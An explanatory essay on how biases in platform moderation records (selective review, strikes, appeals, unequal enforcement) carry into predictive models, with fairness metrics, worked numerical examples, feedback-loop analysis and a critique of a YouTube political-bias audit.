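# Fairness in Platform Moderation Records and in Predictions Made from Them

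## Moderation records, predictions and measures of fairness

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts and accounts may stay on an online platform. Companies such as Meta, YouTube and X write rules against content such as threats, hate speech and spam, and enforce them with both software and human reviewers. On Reddit, volunteers do most of this work inside each community, or "subreddit". A platform's moderation record is the stored history of these decisions, including removals, warnings, suspensions and appeals. A sanction is any action against a post or an account under the rules.

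Platforms and researchers use moderation records to train predictive models. Each training example has a label, such as "suspended" or "not suspended". The label records what a moderator or filter did, which may differ from what the user deserved. If past moderators were harsher on one group, a model that accurately reproduces their decisions will be harsher on that group too. Checking for this requires a definition of unequal treatment and a record good enough to apply it to.

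### From report to sanction

Software checks Facebook posts as they go up, and users can also report them. According to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, the software decides clear cases and people review doubtful ones. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that the system may remove a post automatically if the post almost certainly breaks a rule. Less certain cases join a queue for human review. The queue ranks posts by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule, so a person may never read a reported post.

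Moderation records leave out posts that nobody reviewed. Anyone who trains a model on these records may assume that a post was acceptable because it was not sanctioned, which is often wrong. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), trained native speakers annotated 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and Twitter had suspended only 8.4% of the users who posted them. Statisticians call labels selective when, as here, they exist only for the cases somebody chose to examine.

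That choice can depend on luck or on whom the victim knows. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a ruling by the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, concerns an Instagram account that twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta reviewed neither image until the journalist complained to employees she happened to know. In its first internal review, Meta removed only a different, insulting post, and it found the threats in a second review.

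When a reviewer finds a violation, the platform removes the post and records the category of rule it broke, but little of the reviewer's reasoning. In a 2022 case, Meta told the Oversight Board that it could not explain why two reviewers had wrongly removed a post, and that moderators need not document their reasons beyond classifying the violation. Reddit's volunteer moderators also often leave reasons out of their records. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied 24 subreddits that publish their moderation logs and found an interpretable reason for only 594,000 of 3.7 million comments. Almost 40% of comments were in the log because moderators were reviewing the whole thread, so the comments' wording may have played no part.

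Removal also takes the text out of public view. Tonneau and colleagues could study deleted tweets only because they worked from a copy made ten minutes after posting. Outsiders often can't tell whether the platform removed a missing tweet, since users also delete their own posts. Of the hateful tweets in the sample, 20.4% were gone after five months, but only 8.6% were gone because Twitter had suspended the account, the one cause that outsiders can confidently attribute to the platform. The company may hold more than outsiders can see. YouTube, for example, can penalise a user for content that the user has already deleted.

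When a platform removes a post, it may also give the account a strike, which is a mark against it. Meta does not issue a strike for every violation. For most rules it gives none if the post is more than 90 days old, and strikes expire after a year. Meta's *Restricting accounts* lists the penalties on Facebook: a warning for the first strike, limits on features such as posting in groups for the second to the sixth, a one-day ban on creating content for the seventh, and then longer bans, reaching 30 days from the tenth. Users who keep breaking the rules lose their accounts. Instagram also counts strikes, but the Oversight Board learned that its users lose only the ability to broadcast live before Instagram permanently disables their accounts. On YouTube, a first violation typically brings a warning, and a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days may be terminated. The number of strikes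 on an account is therefore a poor measure of how many violations it has, and it means different things on different platforms.

A platform can also remove an account for a single serious offence. The Instagram account that threatened the journalist was close to Meta's strike limit but had not reached it when Meta disabled it for the threats. A dataset with a single "suspended" column groups such users with people who accumulated many minor violations, and outsiders can seldom tell them apart. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X, found that X had suspended 96.8% of the 734,173 accounts that the researchers identified as coordinated and 22% of a random sample of other Chinese-language accounts. X does not publish its reasons for individual suspensions, so outsiders cannot tell how many of that 22% had broken a rule.

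The last step is the appeal. If Meta finds that it made a mistake, it restores the post and deletes the strike. This is right for the user but complicates analysis, because data collected before the appeal contain a false label and a strike count taken afterwards has no trace of the error. Mistakes that nobody appeals remain in the data as violations. Many of the more than 750 public comments that the Oversight Board received on the Instagram case came from users who said that they could not appeal or had never received an explanation. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the comments can't be used to estimate how common these problems are, but they are reason enough not to treat the absence of an appeal as agreement.

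Reddit's published logs are better here because they preserve each action in order. Bots took 44% of the 4.3 million actions that Alipour and colleagues examined, and moderators contradicted each other in about one case in seven. When a bot acted first in such a dispute, it removed the comment 95% of the time, and if a human acted last, a human approval usually came straight after the bot's removal. It therefore matters a good deal whether a researcher uses the first action or the last as the label, and Alipour and colleagues use the last. The subreddits they studied chose to publish their logs and are mostly political or controversial, so the rate of disputes may differ elsewhere on Reddit.

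### Three prediction tasks

"Predicting moderation outcomes" can mean several things, and the fairness problems differ between them.

The most common task is to predict whether a post will be removed. *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (Tessa, Cima and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes systems that do this for YouTube videos, tweets containing false information and Reddit posts. Moderators use these systems to find the posts that most need attention, and sometimes let the software act by itself under conditions they set. Researchers also use them to work out what a secretive platform removes in practice. Platforms also train software on their own decisions. Meta, for example, uses every human reviewer's decision to train its technology. Tonneau and colleagues report that platforms have been cutting human review in favour of AI, so the decisions of earlier reviewers may keep shaping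 enforcement after they leave.

A second task is to predict whether an account will be sanctioned. This account-level prediction is a score or class based on months of behaviour, on contacts and often on earlier sanctions. A mistake about an account does more harm than one about a single post, since the person may lose an audience, a business contact or years of messages. Whole communities can be assessed in the same way. In *To Act or React*, Habib, Musa and colleagues (2019) predicted, often months ahead, which subreddits would develop into the kind that Reddit bans. They wanted to shorten the list of communities that administrators must watch and to give administrators a defensible reason for intervening. *Who's Blocking Whom?* (2026) studies a related problem on the social network Bluesky, in which the sanction is a block by another user.

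The third task is to predict how a user will react to a sanction. Tessa and colleagues predicted which users would abandon Reddit after it banned about 2,000 subreddits in June 2020. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) estimated how activity, toxicity and range of participation changed after a Reddit intervention among 16,800 users, as a group rather than individually. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) links 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit to what the users did next. An administrator could use such results to choose between a warning and a ban, or to avoid driving away users who bring in revenue. The label in this task is the user's own behaviour, so a moderator's prejudice does not directly determine it. That prejudice still affects who is in the data, because only users whom the platform sanctioned, or whose community it closed, have a reaction to measure.

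### Counting errors

A yes-or-no prediction can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Let Y be 1 if a post breaks the rule and 0 if it does not, and let Ŷ be 1 if the system flags the post and 0 if it lets the post through. A "positive" prediction here means that the post is flagged, which is bad for its author. In hiring or lending, the positive outcome is usually the welcome one, and *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, warns that this reversal often causes confusion.

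The table shows how a hypothetical filter would classify 100,000 tweets. We assume that 0.29% of them are hateful, which is the average share that Tonneau and colleagues estimated for Twitter. The filter catches 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Hateful (Y = 1) | Not hateful (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (Ŷ = 1) | 232 true positives | 997 false positives |
| Not flagged (Ŷ = 0) | 58 false negatives | 98,713 true negatives |

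The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of violations that the filter catches, which is 232 out of 290, or 80%. The vertical bar means "given that". The false negative rate is the other 20%. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of acceptable tweets that the filter wrongly flags, here 1%. Because acceptable tweets are so much more numerous than hateful ones, even this 1% rate means that fewer than one in five of the flagged tweets are hateful. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem, since the filter classifies 98.9% of the tweets correctly, and a filter that never flagged anything would classify 99.7% correctly.

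### Three measures of fairness

Let A be the group a user belongs to, and let a and b be two such groups. *Classification* reduces the dozens of published fairness criteria to three basic ones.

Demographic parity, also called independence, requires the system to flag each group at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

A filter satisfies demographic parity if it removes the same share of each group's comments, for example 2% of newcomers' comments and 2% of established members' comments. This is easy to compute from a moderation record because it doesn't require knowing who broke the rules. For the same reason, the measure can miss serious unfairness. A platform could remove 2% of one group's comments after careful review and 2% of the other's more or less at random, and still satisfy it. A fair filter can also fail the measure when one group has a higher base rate, meaning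 that a larger share of its members break the rule.

Equalised odds, also called separation, requires equal error rates. Among those who broke the rule, and separately among those who did not, the system must flag each group at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

A suspension model satisfies equalized odds across languages if, for example, it flags 70% of spammers and 1% of honest users among both English and Arabic writers. The measure focuses on who is harmed by the model's mistakes. It is hard to apply because it requires knowing which users actually spammed, and a moderation record contains sanctions, not verified violations.

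Calibration concerns systems that produce a risk score R between 0 and 1. A given score should correspond to the same actual frequency of violations in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a

If a model's scores are calibrated, about 30 of every 100 accounts with a score of 0.3 should turn out to break the rule, and this should hold for both men and women. Moderators who use one cut-off for everybody depend on this property, but they cannot use it to determine whether any particular account breaks the rule. Ordinary training often produces calibrated scores, though only with respect to the label the model was trained on. When groups break the rule at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both calibration and equalised odds, so anyone testing a system has to decide which matters more.

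Measuring fairness also requires deciding which groups to compare. United States law protects categories that include race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth. *Classification* points out that leaving such a category out of the data does not prevent a model from inferring it, since many weak clues together can reveal it. On a social platform, these might be language, vocabulary and the accounts a person follows. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a teaching text, notes that the groups compared are often, but not always, legally protected. A community can have its own reasons to look at other groups. For example, no discrimination statute covers new users, but a site that depends on recruiting new contributors has good reason to check whether its filters drive them away.

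### Rule, enforcement and model

Newcomers also show why we need to find the source of a gap between groups before we can correct it. Some of the Reddit removals that Alipour and colleagues catalogued happened because the account was too new or had too little "karma", the score that users earn from other people's votes, and not because of what the comment contained. Here the rule itself burdens newcomers, so applying it with perfect consistency would not remove the burden. A community that wants to remove it would need a different rule.

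Platforms can enforce the same rule unequally. The rule against threats covered every Instagram user, but the journalist got it enforced through her contacts at Meta, and the Oversight Board noted that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse. Testing for this kind of unfairness requires comparing people who did the same thing, because a difference in sanction rates may reflect a difference in behaviour. Macpherson (2025), in *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?*, reviewed eight years of studies for the advocacy group Public Knowledge and concluded that where platforms sanction conservative users more, they do so because those users break the rules more often. But she found that platforms disproportionately moderated marginalised groups even when their posts broke no rule, and attributed this variously to how policies were drafted, to biased algorithms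 and training data, and to automated systems that miss cultural context.

A model trained on enforcement can add further faults. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) tested 60 classifiers, each trained on a subreddit's removals, with 50 artificial comments that mentioned "mod" but did not criticise any moderator. Sixteen of the classifiers flagged all 50. They probably learned this from the training data, since moderators in 16% of the subreddits had removed more than 90% of comments containing the word. Many of those comments may have been abusive, and the classifiers may have flagged the artificial ones for other reasons, such as odd wording. Still, a classifier that flags every harmless mention of a moderator has learned a pattern of enforcement rather than the written rule.

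A fairness test that takes the moderation record as the truth will not detect the moderators' prejudices. If "removed" is used to mean "broke the rule", a model can satisfy equalised odds exactly while repeating every one of those prejudices. *Classification* makes the general point that satisfying a fairness criterion "does no good" when the target is inadequate, and that if nobody can agree on an adequate target, it may be best to stop using supervised learning for the purpose.

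## How unequal enforcement becomes unequal prediction: a worked example

Suppose a platform has two groups of users, A and B, with 5,000 people in each. In both groups, 500 people break the rules, so the base rate is 10%. Moderators review 40% of the users in A and 80% of those in B, perhaps because B's posts attract more reports. Within each group, violators and innocent users are equally likely to be reviewed. In both groups, the moderators sanction 90% of the violators they review. They also mistakenly sanction 2% of the innocent users they review in A and 5% of those they review in B.

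| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| True violators | 500 | 500 |
| Violators reviewed | 200 | 400 |
| Innocent users reviewed | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Violators sanctioned | 180 | 360 |
| Innocent users sanctioned | 36 | 180 |
| All users sanctioned | 216 (4.3%) | 540 (10.8%) |

Someone who had only the last row would think that people in B break the rules two and a half times as often as people in A. Most of the 324-sanction gap comes from unequal review. If the moderators had reviewed 80% of A and kept their 2% error rate, they would have sanctioned 432 people in A, which is 216 more. If they had still reviewed 40% of A but made mistakes at B's rate, they would have sanctioned 270, which is 54 more. The remaining 54 sanctions come from B's higher error rate applying to twice as many people.

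Innocent users in B are five times as likely to be sanctioned as innocent users in A (4% against 0.8%). In A, 320 violators escape sanction, compared with 140 in B. A sanction is therefore weaker evidence against someone in B. Of the sanctioned users, 83% in A broke the rules, but only 67% in B did. Among users with a clean record, 6.7% in A are violators, compared with 3.1% in B. So if two users have the same history, the one from A is more likely to be a violator.

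### What a model learns from this record

Now the platform trains a model to predict whom the moderators will sanction. If the model's only input is each user's group, its most accurate predictions are 4.3% for A and 10.8% for B. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved a general version of this for police searches. When a model predicts the human decision itself, more bias against a group can only raise that group's scores. They note that a model can also inherit the bias if the analyst counts everyone the police did not search as innocent. A platform does the same when it labels unreviewed users "not suspended".

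Giving the model each user's past sanctions does not solve the problem. Suppose the moderators review the same users again a year later, at the same rates, and the same people are still breaking the rules. They will again sanction 30% of the users they sanctioned in A the first year, and 49% of those in B. An accurate model will therefore give a sanctioned user from B a higher score than one from A, although the user from A is more likely to be breaking the rules.

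*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) describes the same reversal in criminal justice, where models predict arrest because nobody can observe all crime. In a heavily policed neighbourhood, a person can build up the same arrest record with fewer offences. If two people have the same record and neighbourhood has little effect on crime, the one from the heavily policed area has probably offended less. Adding neighbourhood to a model will then improve its predictions of arrest and worsen its predictions of crime. The paper concludes that a developer should leave out a feature if, with the other features held fixed, it is associated with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. This rule is hard to apply because the developer seldom knows the true behaviour. The paper's own test, on 25,918 felony cases from a US county, had to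 use simulated data on who went on to offend.

By that rule, the invented platform should delete the group column, but other columns can stand in for it. Suppose that 90% of B and 10% of A write in a particular language, and that within each group, language makes no difference to who gets sanctioned. Moderators would then have sanctioned 10.2% of the people who write in that language and 5.0% of everyone else. A model given language but not group would assign members of B an average score of 9.6% and members of A 5.5%, which preserves almost two thirds of the original gap. If people mostly befriend others in their own group and join the same communities, columns recording friendships and communities would let the model recover more of the gap. Past sanctions also carry the moderators' mistakes forward, because 180 innocent people in B have been sanctioned, compared with only 36 in A.

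In real data, suspension rates can differ widely by language. In the supplement to their study of Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues report that the platform had suspended 27% of the sampled users who wrote in Arabic and 2% of those who wrote in Spanish. After adjusting for activity, followers and verification, Arabic accounts were about 12 percentage points more likely to be suspended than English ones. Spam and other violations may have been more common in some languages, so the gap doesn't prove unfair treatment. Hate speech does not seem to explain it, though. Twitter suspended 12% of the Arabic writers who had posted a hateful tweet in the sample and 27% of the others, although the first group had only 75 users. A model trained on these suspensions would predict a higher risk for accounts that write in Arabic, whatever the reason for the gap.

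Past decisions can also influence a model that was not trained on them. In one set-up in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a general-purpose AI model receives the platform's policy and ten earlier posts for each type of violation, along with the decisions on them. If moderators had been harsher on B, those examples could make the model harsher on B too. The study did not test for this.

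### Cases that nobody reviewed

The standard account of missing labels comes from bail decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, notes that unless the judge releases a defendant, the court never learns whether that person would have failed to return. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that defendants who cannot afford bail may stay in jail, so poverty also affects whose outcomes are missing.

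Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction for comparing a model with human judges when outcomes are missing for the defendants the judges detained. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, because most outcomes are known for that group. The researcher removes the defendants the model rates riskiest until the share still released matches a stricter judge's, then compares how many of the remaining defendants fail to return with how many of the stricter judge's releases do. A platform could try something similar if its moderators received comparable cases but some reviewed a far larger share of them than others.

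A bail dataset leaves the outcome blank for detained defendants, but a moderation record may not distinguish users who were never reviewed from those whom a moderator cleared. On the invented platform, moderators did not review 3,000 people in A and 1,000 in B. Even if every review had been correct, the platform could conclude only that between 4% and 64% of A broke the rules, and between 8% and 28% of B. Those ranges overlap, so the platform could not tell which group had the higher share of rule-breakers.

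Narrower answers require an assumption about how cases came up for review. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies the trade-off between a model's accuracy and its fairness, obtains exact results by assuming that chance determines which cases have labels among those that look alike in the data. When decision-makers act on information missing from the data, it obtains only upper and lower limits. On the invented platform, review is random within each group, so the platform can leave unreviewed users out of the calculation. Moderators sanctioned 10.8% of the people they reviewed in A and 13.5% in B. This comparison removes more than half of the gap, and the rest is due to mistakes about innocent people.

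Real moderators look for likely violators, so discarding the unreviewed users can mislead in the other direction. Suppose they choose which 40% of A to review using signs that are not in the record, and so reach 350 of the 500 violators. In B they review nearly everyone and reach 480. Violators then make up 17.5% of the reviewed users in A and 12% of those in B, so a model trained on correct labels for reviewed users would rate A as riskier. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal". Their proof assumes that a search reveals the truth, as it does when police look for contraband. If the labels are instead the moderators' own decisions, with the error rates used above, the figures become 17.4% and 15.2%, so the mistakes about B cancel part of the reversal. Whether the model is harsher on A or on B therefore depends on how the moderators chose their cases, which a list of sanctions does not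 show.

Statistical corrections for selection usually require every case to have a real chance of review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this requirement often fails when experts select the cases, since some defendants, for example, are not eligible for bail. A post at the bottom of a long moderation queue similarly has little or no chance of review.

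### A second round

So far the model has only made predictions, but on platforms such as Facebook, software also chooses which posts people review, and the reviewers' decisions then train the software. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) points out that the software therefore gets no labels for the posts it does not send to reviewers. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023, so people could check only a tiny fraction of the posts the software passed over.

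This creates a feedback loop, in which a model's predictions affect the data that later train it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models such a loop as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day the police draw a ball and patrol the neighbourhood of that colour. If they find a crime there, they put the ball back and add another of the same colour. When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols each receives is random, with odds that depend on how many balls of each colour the urn started with, so the police never learn that the rates are equal. When the rates are 10% and 11%, all patrols eventually go to the neighbourhood with the higher rate. In a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, the police eventually sent every patrol to one of two districts, although its share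 of the crime justified only 57% of them.

Suppose the invented platform goes through a similar second round, again with capacity for 6,000 reviews, and divides them between the groups in proportion to their first-round sanctions. The same people break the rules, the moderators' error rates stay the same, review within each group is still random, and all sanctioned users return. The last row of the table shows a cruder alternative, in which moderators start with the highest scores and work down, and the scores depend only on group.

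| | Reviewed in A | Reviewed in B | Sanctioned in A | Sanctioned in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2,000 | 4,000 | 216 | 540 |
| Second round, in proportion to past sanctions | 1,714 | 4,286 | 185 | 579 |
| Second round, highest scores first | 1,000 | 5,000 | 108 | 675 |

Under the proportional rule, B's sanctions rise from 2.5 to 3.1 times A's, though nobody's behaviour has changed. If the platform kept repeating the procedure with the latest figures, moderators would be reviewing every member of B by the sixth round. The gap widens because 13.5% of reviews in B lead to a sanction, compared with 10.8% in A. The extra mistakes in B have the same effect as the slightly higher crime rate in the urn. If moderators made mistakes at the same rate in both groups, they would keep reviewing twice as many people in B as in A, and the gap would stay the same.

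Ensign and colleagues used mathematics and simulation, and Lykouris and Weng's work on moderation is also theoretical. To measure the loop on a real platform, researchers would need to know which users moderators reviewed and cleared, as well as which they sanctioned, and public data seldom include this.

### Appeals, reports and random review

Appeals can stop the gap from widening, but only under generous assumptions. Suppose every wrongly sanctioned user appeals and wins, and the platform deletes those sanctions before it allocates the next reviews. That leaves 180 sanctions in A and 360 in B, so the platform would again review twice as many people in B. Appeals cannot close the gap because they can't add sanctions for the violators in A whom nobody reviewed.

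In practice many people do not appeal. If half of the wrongly sanctioned users in A appealed successfully and a tenth of those in B, the platform would reverse 18 decisions in each group, although it had made five times as many mistakes in B. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, therefore treats successful appeals as a minimum count of wrongful removals. If a platform removes a million posts, reverses 47,000 of the removals and has promised an error rate of no more than 3%, it has missed its target, unless more than 36% of the reversals did not correct a real mistake. The minimum holds however few people appeal, but it does not estimate the total number of wrongful removals. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the method gives less protection to groups that appeal less, and that nobody should use it as evidence about discrimination.

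User reports come from outside the model, but they may not end the loop. In the policing model, residents' reports only weakened it, even when people were assumed to report crime at its true rate. That assumption is doubtful on a social platform. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) mathematically models moderation that relies on users' flags, and warns that such a system can suppress posts because they are "unpopular with dominant groups" rather than harmful.

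Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to crimes found in places that the police visit more often. The equivalent here is to divide each group's sanctions by its review rate, which gives 540 for A and 675 for B. If the platform knows the review rates and review is random within each group, this removes the effect of unequal review, but it doesn't correct the moderators' mistakes.

Random review has the same limitation if the same moderators do it. If they checked 500 randomly chosen people from each group, they would sanction about 54 in A and 68 in B. To discover that the groups behave alike, the platform would need more careful reviewers, preferably ones who did not know which group a user belonged to. They would find about 50 violators in each sample, give or take a dozen or so by chance. The platform would then have to use those results to train the model or allocate reviews;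 otherwise the feedback loop would continue. Lykouris and Weng suggest a scheme that requires less reviewing. It gives priority to a post when the software's estimate for posts of that type is too uncertain, with no more than one such post waiting at a time. This would supply labels where they are scarce, but they assume that human reviewers are always right.

### Suspension as a mark of guilt

Researchers can also mistake enforcement for misconduct. In *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations*, Yang, Hui and Menczer (2020) compared several sets of accounts that discussed the 2018 US midterm elections, and took suspension as "a signal of illicit behaviors". They counted all inaccessible accounts as suspended, including those that users had deleted or made private, because they considered such cases very rare compared with suspension. Randomly chosen accounts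 had the highest suspension rate, closely followed by the most active ones, and the researchers inferred that hyperactivity was not correlated with illicit behaviour by Twitter's standards. That inference depends on Twitter having policed both sets equally well. On the invented platform, a researcher using this method would report far more misconduct in B, and a third of the supposed offenders there would be innocent.

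How much we can infer from a suspension depends on the offence and the place. In the main sample that Tonneau and colleagues drew, 8.4% of users who had posted a hateful tweet were suspended, compared with 8.2% of everyone else, so suspension was almost useless as a sign of hate speech. In a second sample, from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, the figures were 8.8% and 3.3%, and 19 of the 28 suspended users with hateful tweets were in India. Some of the suspended users without a hateful tweet in these samples may have posted hate on another day.

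In *How does Twitter account moderation work?*, Pierri, Luceri and colleagues (2022) compared suspended accounts with "legitimate" active ones during the war in Ukraine and the French election, but acknowledged that they could only speculate about why Twitter suspended any given account. They also describe an earlier model, by Seyler and colleagues, that distinguished suspended from regular users with up to 82% accuracy. That figure measures how well the model matched Twitter's decisions, including the wrong ones. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, a 2026 study of Chinese-language accounts, uses X's suspensions more carefully, as "external corroboration rather than ground truth", and warns against treating the suspension rates as a measure of how accurately the study identified coordinated accounts.

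## Removed comments on YouTube, Reddit and Ravelry: testing for political bias

In 2018, two committees of the House of Representatives held hearings on how social media companies filter content, as US conservatives complained that the companies were censoring them. The complaints rested mostly on anecdotes. *Bias Misperceived* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2019) tested the complaints using 84,068 comments posted under 258 political videos on YouTube.

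The researchers studied videos that the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact had examined. They used a set of comments downloaded in January 2018, looked for them again in June, and treated the roughly 3.2% that had disappeared as removed. To classify the videos, they matched YouTube channels to websites with existing scores, which ran from −1 if only Democrats shared the site on Twitter to 1 if only Republicans did. They counted a video as right-leaning if its channel scored above zero, and as extreme if the score was above 0.5 or below −0.5.

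On YouTube, 4.20% of comments under right-leaning videos were removed, compared with 2.35% under left-leaning ones, so the platform failed the test of demographic parity. This raw difference seemed to support the conservatives' claim of bias. But the comments under right-leaning videos also contained more swearing and slurs, and the videos had more dislikes and were more likely to contain false claims. Any of these could have led to more removals.

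### Matching similar comments

Suppose there are 1,000 comments under left-leaning videos, of which 100 contain swearing, and 1,000 under right-leaning videos, of which 300 do. Suppose also that YouTube removes 10% of comments with swearing and 2% of the rest, regardless of the video's political leaning. It would then remove 2.8% of comments under left-leaning videos and 4.4% under right-leaning ones. If we compare only comments with swearing, or only comments without, the gap disappears.

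This becomes impractical with many traits. Jiang and colleagues controlled for 14: eight categories of words, the video's views, likes and dislikes, whether its channel was extreme, whether fact-checkers had found it false, and whether the comment came before or after the fact-check. These allow 131,072 combinations, which is more than the number of comments, so most comments would have no exact counterpart on the other side. The researchers used propensity scores instead, in four steps:

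1. Record the traits of each comment and its video. Call them J.
2. Use a logistic regression to estimate, from those traits alone, the probability that the comment is under a right-leaning video, P(right | J). This is the propensity score. In the invented example it is 0.75 for a comment with swearing, because 300 of the 400 such comments are on the right, and 0.44 for any other comment.
3. Match each comment with the two comments from the other side whose scores are closest to its own.
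4. Average the differences in removal between matched comments, and repeat the calculation on random resamples of the data to estimate the margin of error.

The propensity score is useful because, among comments with the same score, the recorded traits are equally common on both sides. Two matched comments may still differ considerably, but the differences average out over many matches. This holds only for recorded traits, and only if the regression estimates the scores well. The score does not measure how likely YouTube is to remove a comment.

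| Comments compared | Raw removal rates | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning and right-leaning videos | 2.35% and 4.20% | 2.51% and 2.52% |
| Centrist and extreme channels | 2.14% and 3.65% | 2.36% and 3.57% |
| False and true videos | 3.42% and 1.92% | 3.32% and 1.17% |
| Before and after a fact-check | 2.73% and 4.20% | 2.87% and 3.54% |

Matching reduced the gap between left and right from 1.85 percentage points to 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.16. The other three gaps remained statistically significant.

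### Which controls are fair?

Controlling for a trait treats any removals associated with it as legitimate. *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2020), a shorter paper on the same data, therefore calls its controls "justifiable" variables. Hate speech clearly qualifies, since YouTube prohibits it, but some of the other controls are harder to defend. The researchers chose the eight word categories because these words predicted removal in a preliminary analysis. The categories include words for public officials, names of foreign countries and personal pronouns, none of which break a rule. Comments under right-leaning videos mentioned officials and foreign countries more often, so if YouTube had been wrongly removing such comments, the controls would have hidden it.

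The controls for the video raise a similar problem. A comment doesn't necessarily break the rules because it appears under an extreme video, even if, as Jiang and colleagues argue, such videos are more likely to call for violence or spread conspiracy theories. Dislikes may come from political opponents, who may also be reporting the comments. Conservatives have accused the fact-checkers of bias too. The result did not change when the researchers simulated a slight bias in the fact-checks. But when they assumed that fact-checkers had been much too harsh on the right and corrected the ratings, comment removal also appeared biased against the right.

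The 2020 paper describes the matched comparison as a test of separation, or equalised odds. Testing separation would require a label for real violations, which Jiang and colleagues did not have. Their word lists score a comment that uses a slur the same as one that quotes the slur to object to it, and they don't detect threats made in polite language. The study therefore compares removal rates among comments with similar measured traits, and can't show whether YouTube removed acceptable comments more often from one side.

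### What the YouTube test could miss

The audit by Jiang and colleagues measures the political leaning of videos rather than commenters, but people often comment on videos they disagree with. *In Times of Crisis*, a 2025 study of French political videos, cites an analysis of 134 million YouTube comments by Wu and Resnick, who found that conservatives were significantly more likely to engage with liberal content than liberals were with conservative content. *In Times of Crisis* also describes the audit as a challenge to common assumptions about partisan censorship, but mixed audiences weaken that challenge. Suppose YouTube removed 3% of conservatives' comments and 2% of liberals', and conservatives wrote 80% of the comments under right-leaning videos and 40% under left-leaning ones. The removal rates would be 2.8% for right-leaning videos and 2.4% for left-leaning ones, so comparing videos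 would show less than half of the real gap. Studies of account suspensions, such as Twitter's after the 2020 US election, can use the users' own politics instead.

We also don't know whether YouTube's staff or software, the channel's owner, or the commenter removed the comments. *Clicks, comments, consequences* (2025), a study of abuse directed at YouTube creators, notes that channel owners can set up word filters, block users and delete comments, and that how much they do so is largely unknown. Jiang and colleagues simulated commenters deleting their own comments by randomly discarding up to half of the missing comments. The left–right result held, but the difference between extreme and centrist channels did not hold when they discarded more than 20%.

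The simulation assumed that commenters had deleted at most half of the missing comments themselves, but the true share may be higher. *PoliTok-DE* (Ruiz, Nanz and colleagues, 2025) followed 743,588 TikTok posts about Germany's 2025 federal election and attributed 67% of those that disappeared to the people who had posted them. That study checked after 16 months rather than five, and people may treat their own videos differently from their comments. The simulation also assumed that commenters on both sides delete their comments at random, so it would miss a real bias if, for example, people on the left were quicker to regret what they wrote.

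The data exclude anything YouTube removed before January 2018, which could be most of its enforcement. According to TikTok figures that Ruiz and colleagues cite, about 94% of that platform's removals for rule-breaking happen within a day of posting. If YouTube was similarly fast, the audit mainly tested how it handled comments that had already passed its filters.

The confidence interval is also probably too narrow. Taken at face value, it rules out a gap larger than about 7% of the removal rate. Political leaning varies only between channels, however, and the sample had 91 channels. The margins of error on the raw rates match the usual formula for independent comments, but comments on the same channel share a channel owner, an audience and often a topic.

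*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit of analysis can matter. Ibrahim and Girmay recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour to test whether TikTok was quietly showing one side to fewer people. When they treated each hourly reading as independent, the gap between pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian videos had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰, which seemed to rule out chance. When they compared the 25 relevant accounts instead, the p-value was 0.81. They then assigned accounts to sides at random, so that there was no real political effect, and the hourly analysis still found a significant gap 95% of the time. Their study measured reach, not removal, and could rule out only fairly large differences. Analyzing the YouTube data by channel would probably leave more room for a bias in either direction,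 and would also make the raw gap less certain.

In further checks by Jiang and colleagues, the left–right result was less stable than the others. A different word list made little difference. But when they left out videos with scores close to zero, whose politics are least clear, the direction of the bias changed with the cut-off. Lowering the threshold for "extreme" from 0.5 to 0.3 produced a significant gap of 0.37 percentage points, more than a tenth of the average removal rate. They describe this gap as a leftward bias of minimal practical importance.

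The study gives good reason not to treat the raw gap as proof of bias against conservatives. But the claim in its conclusion to have "refuted" the theory goes too far, because the test could have missed a small bias or one that varied between channels.

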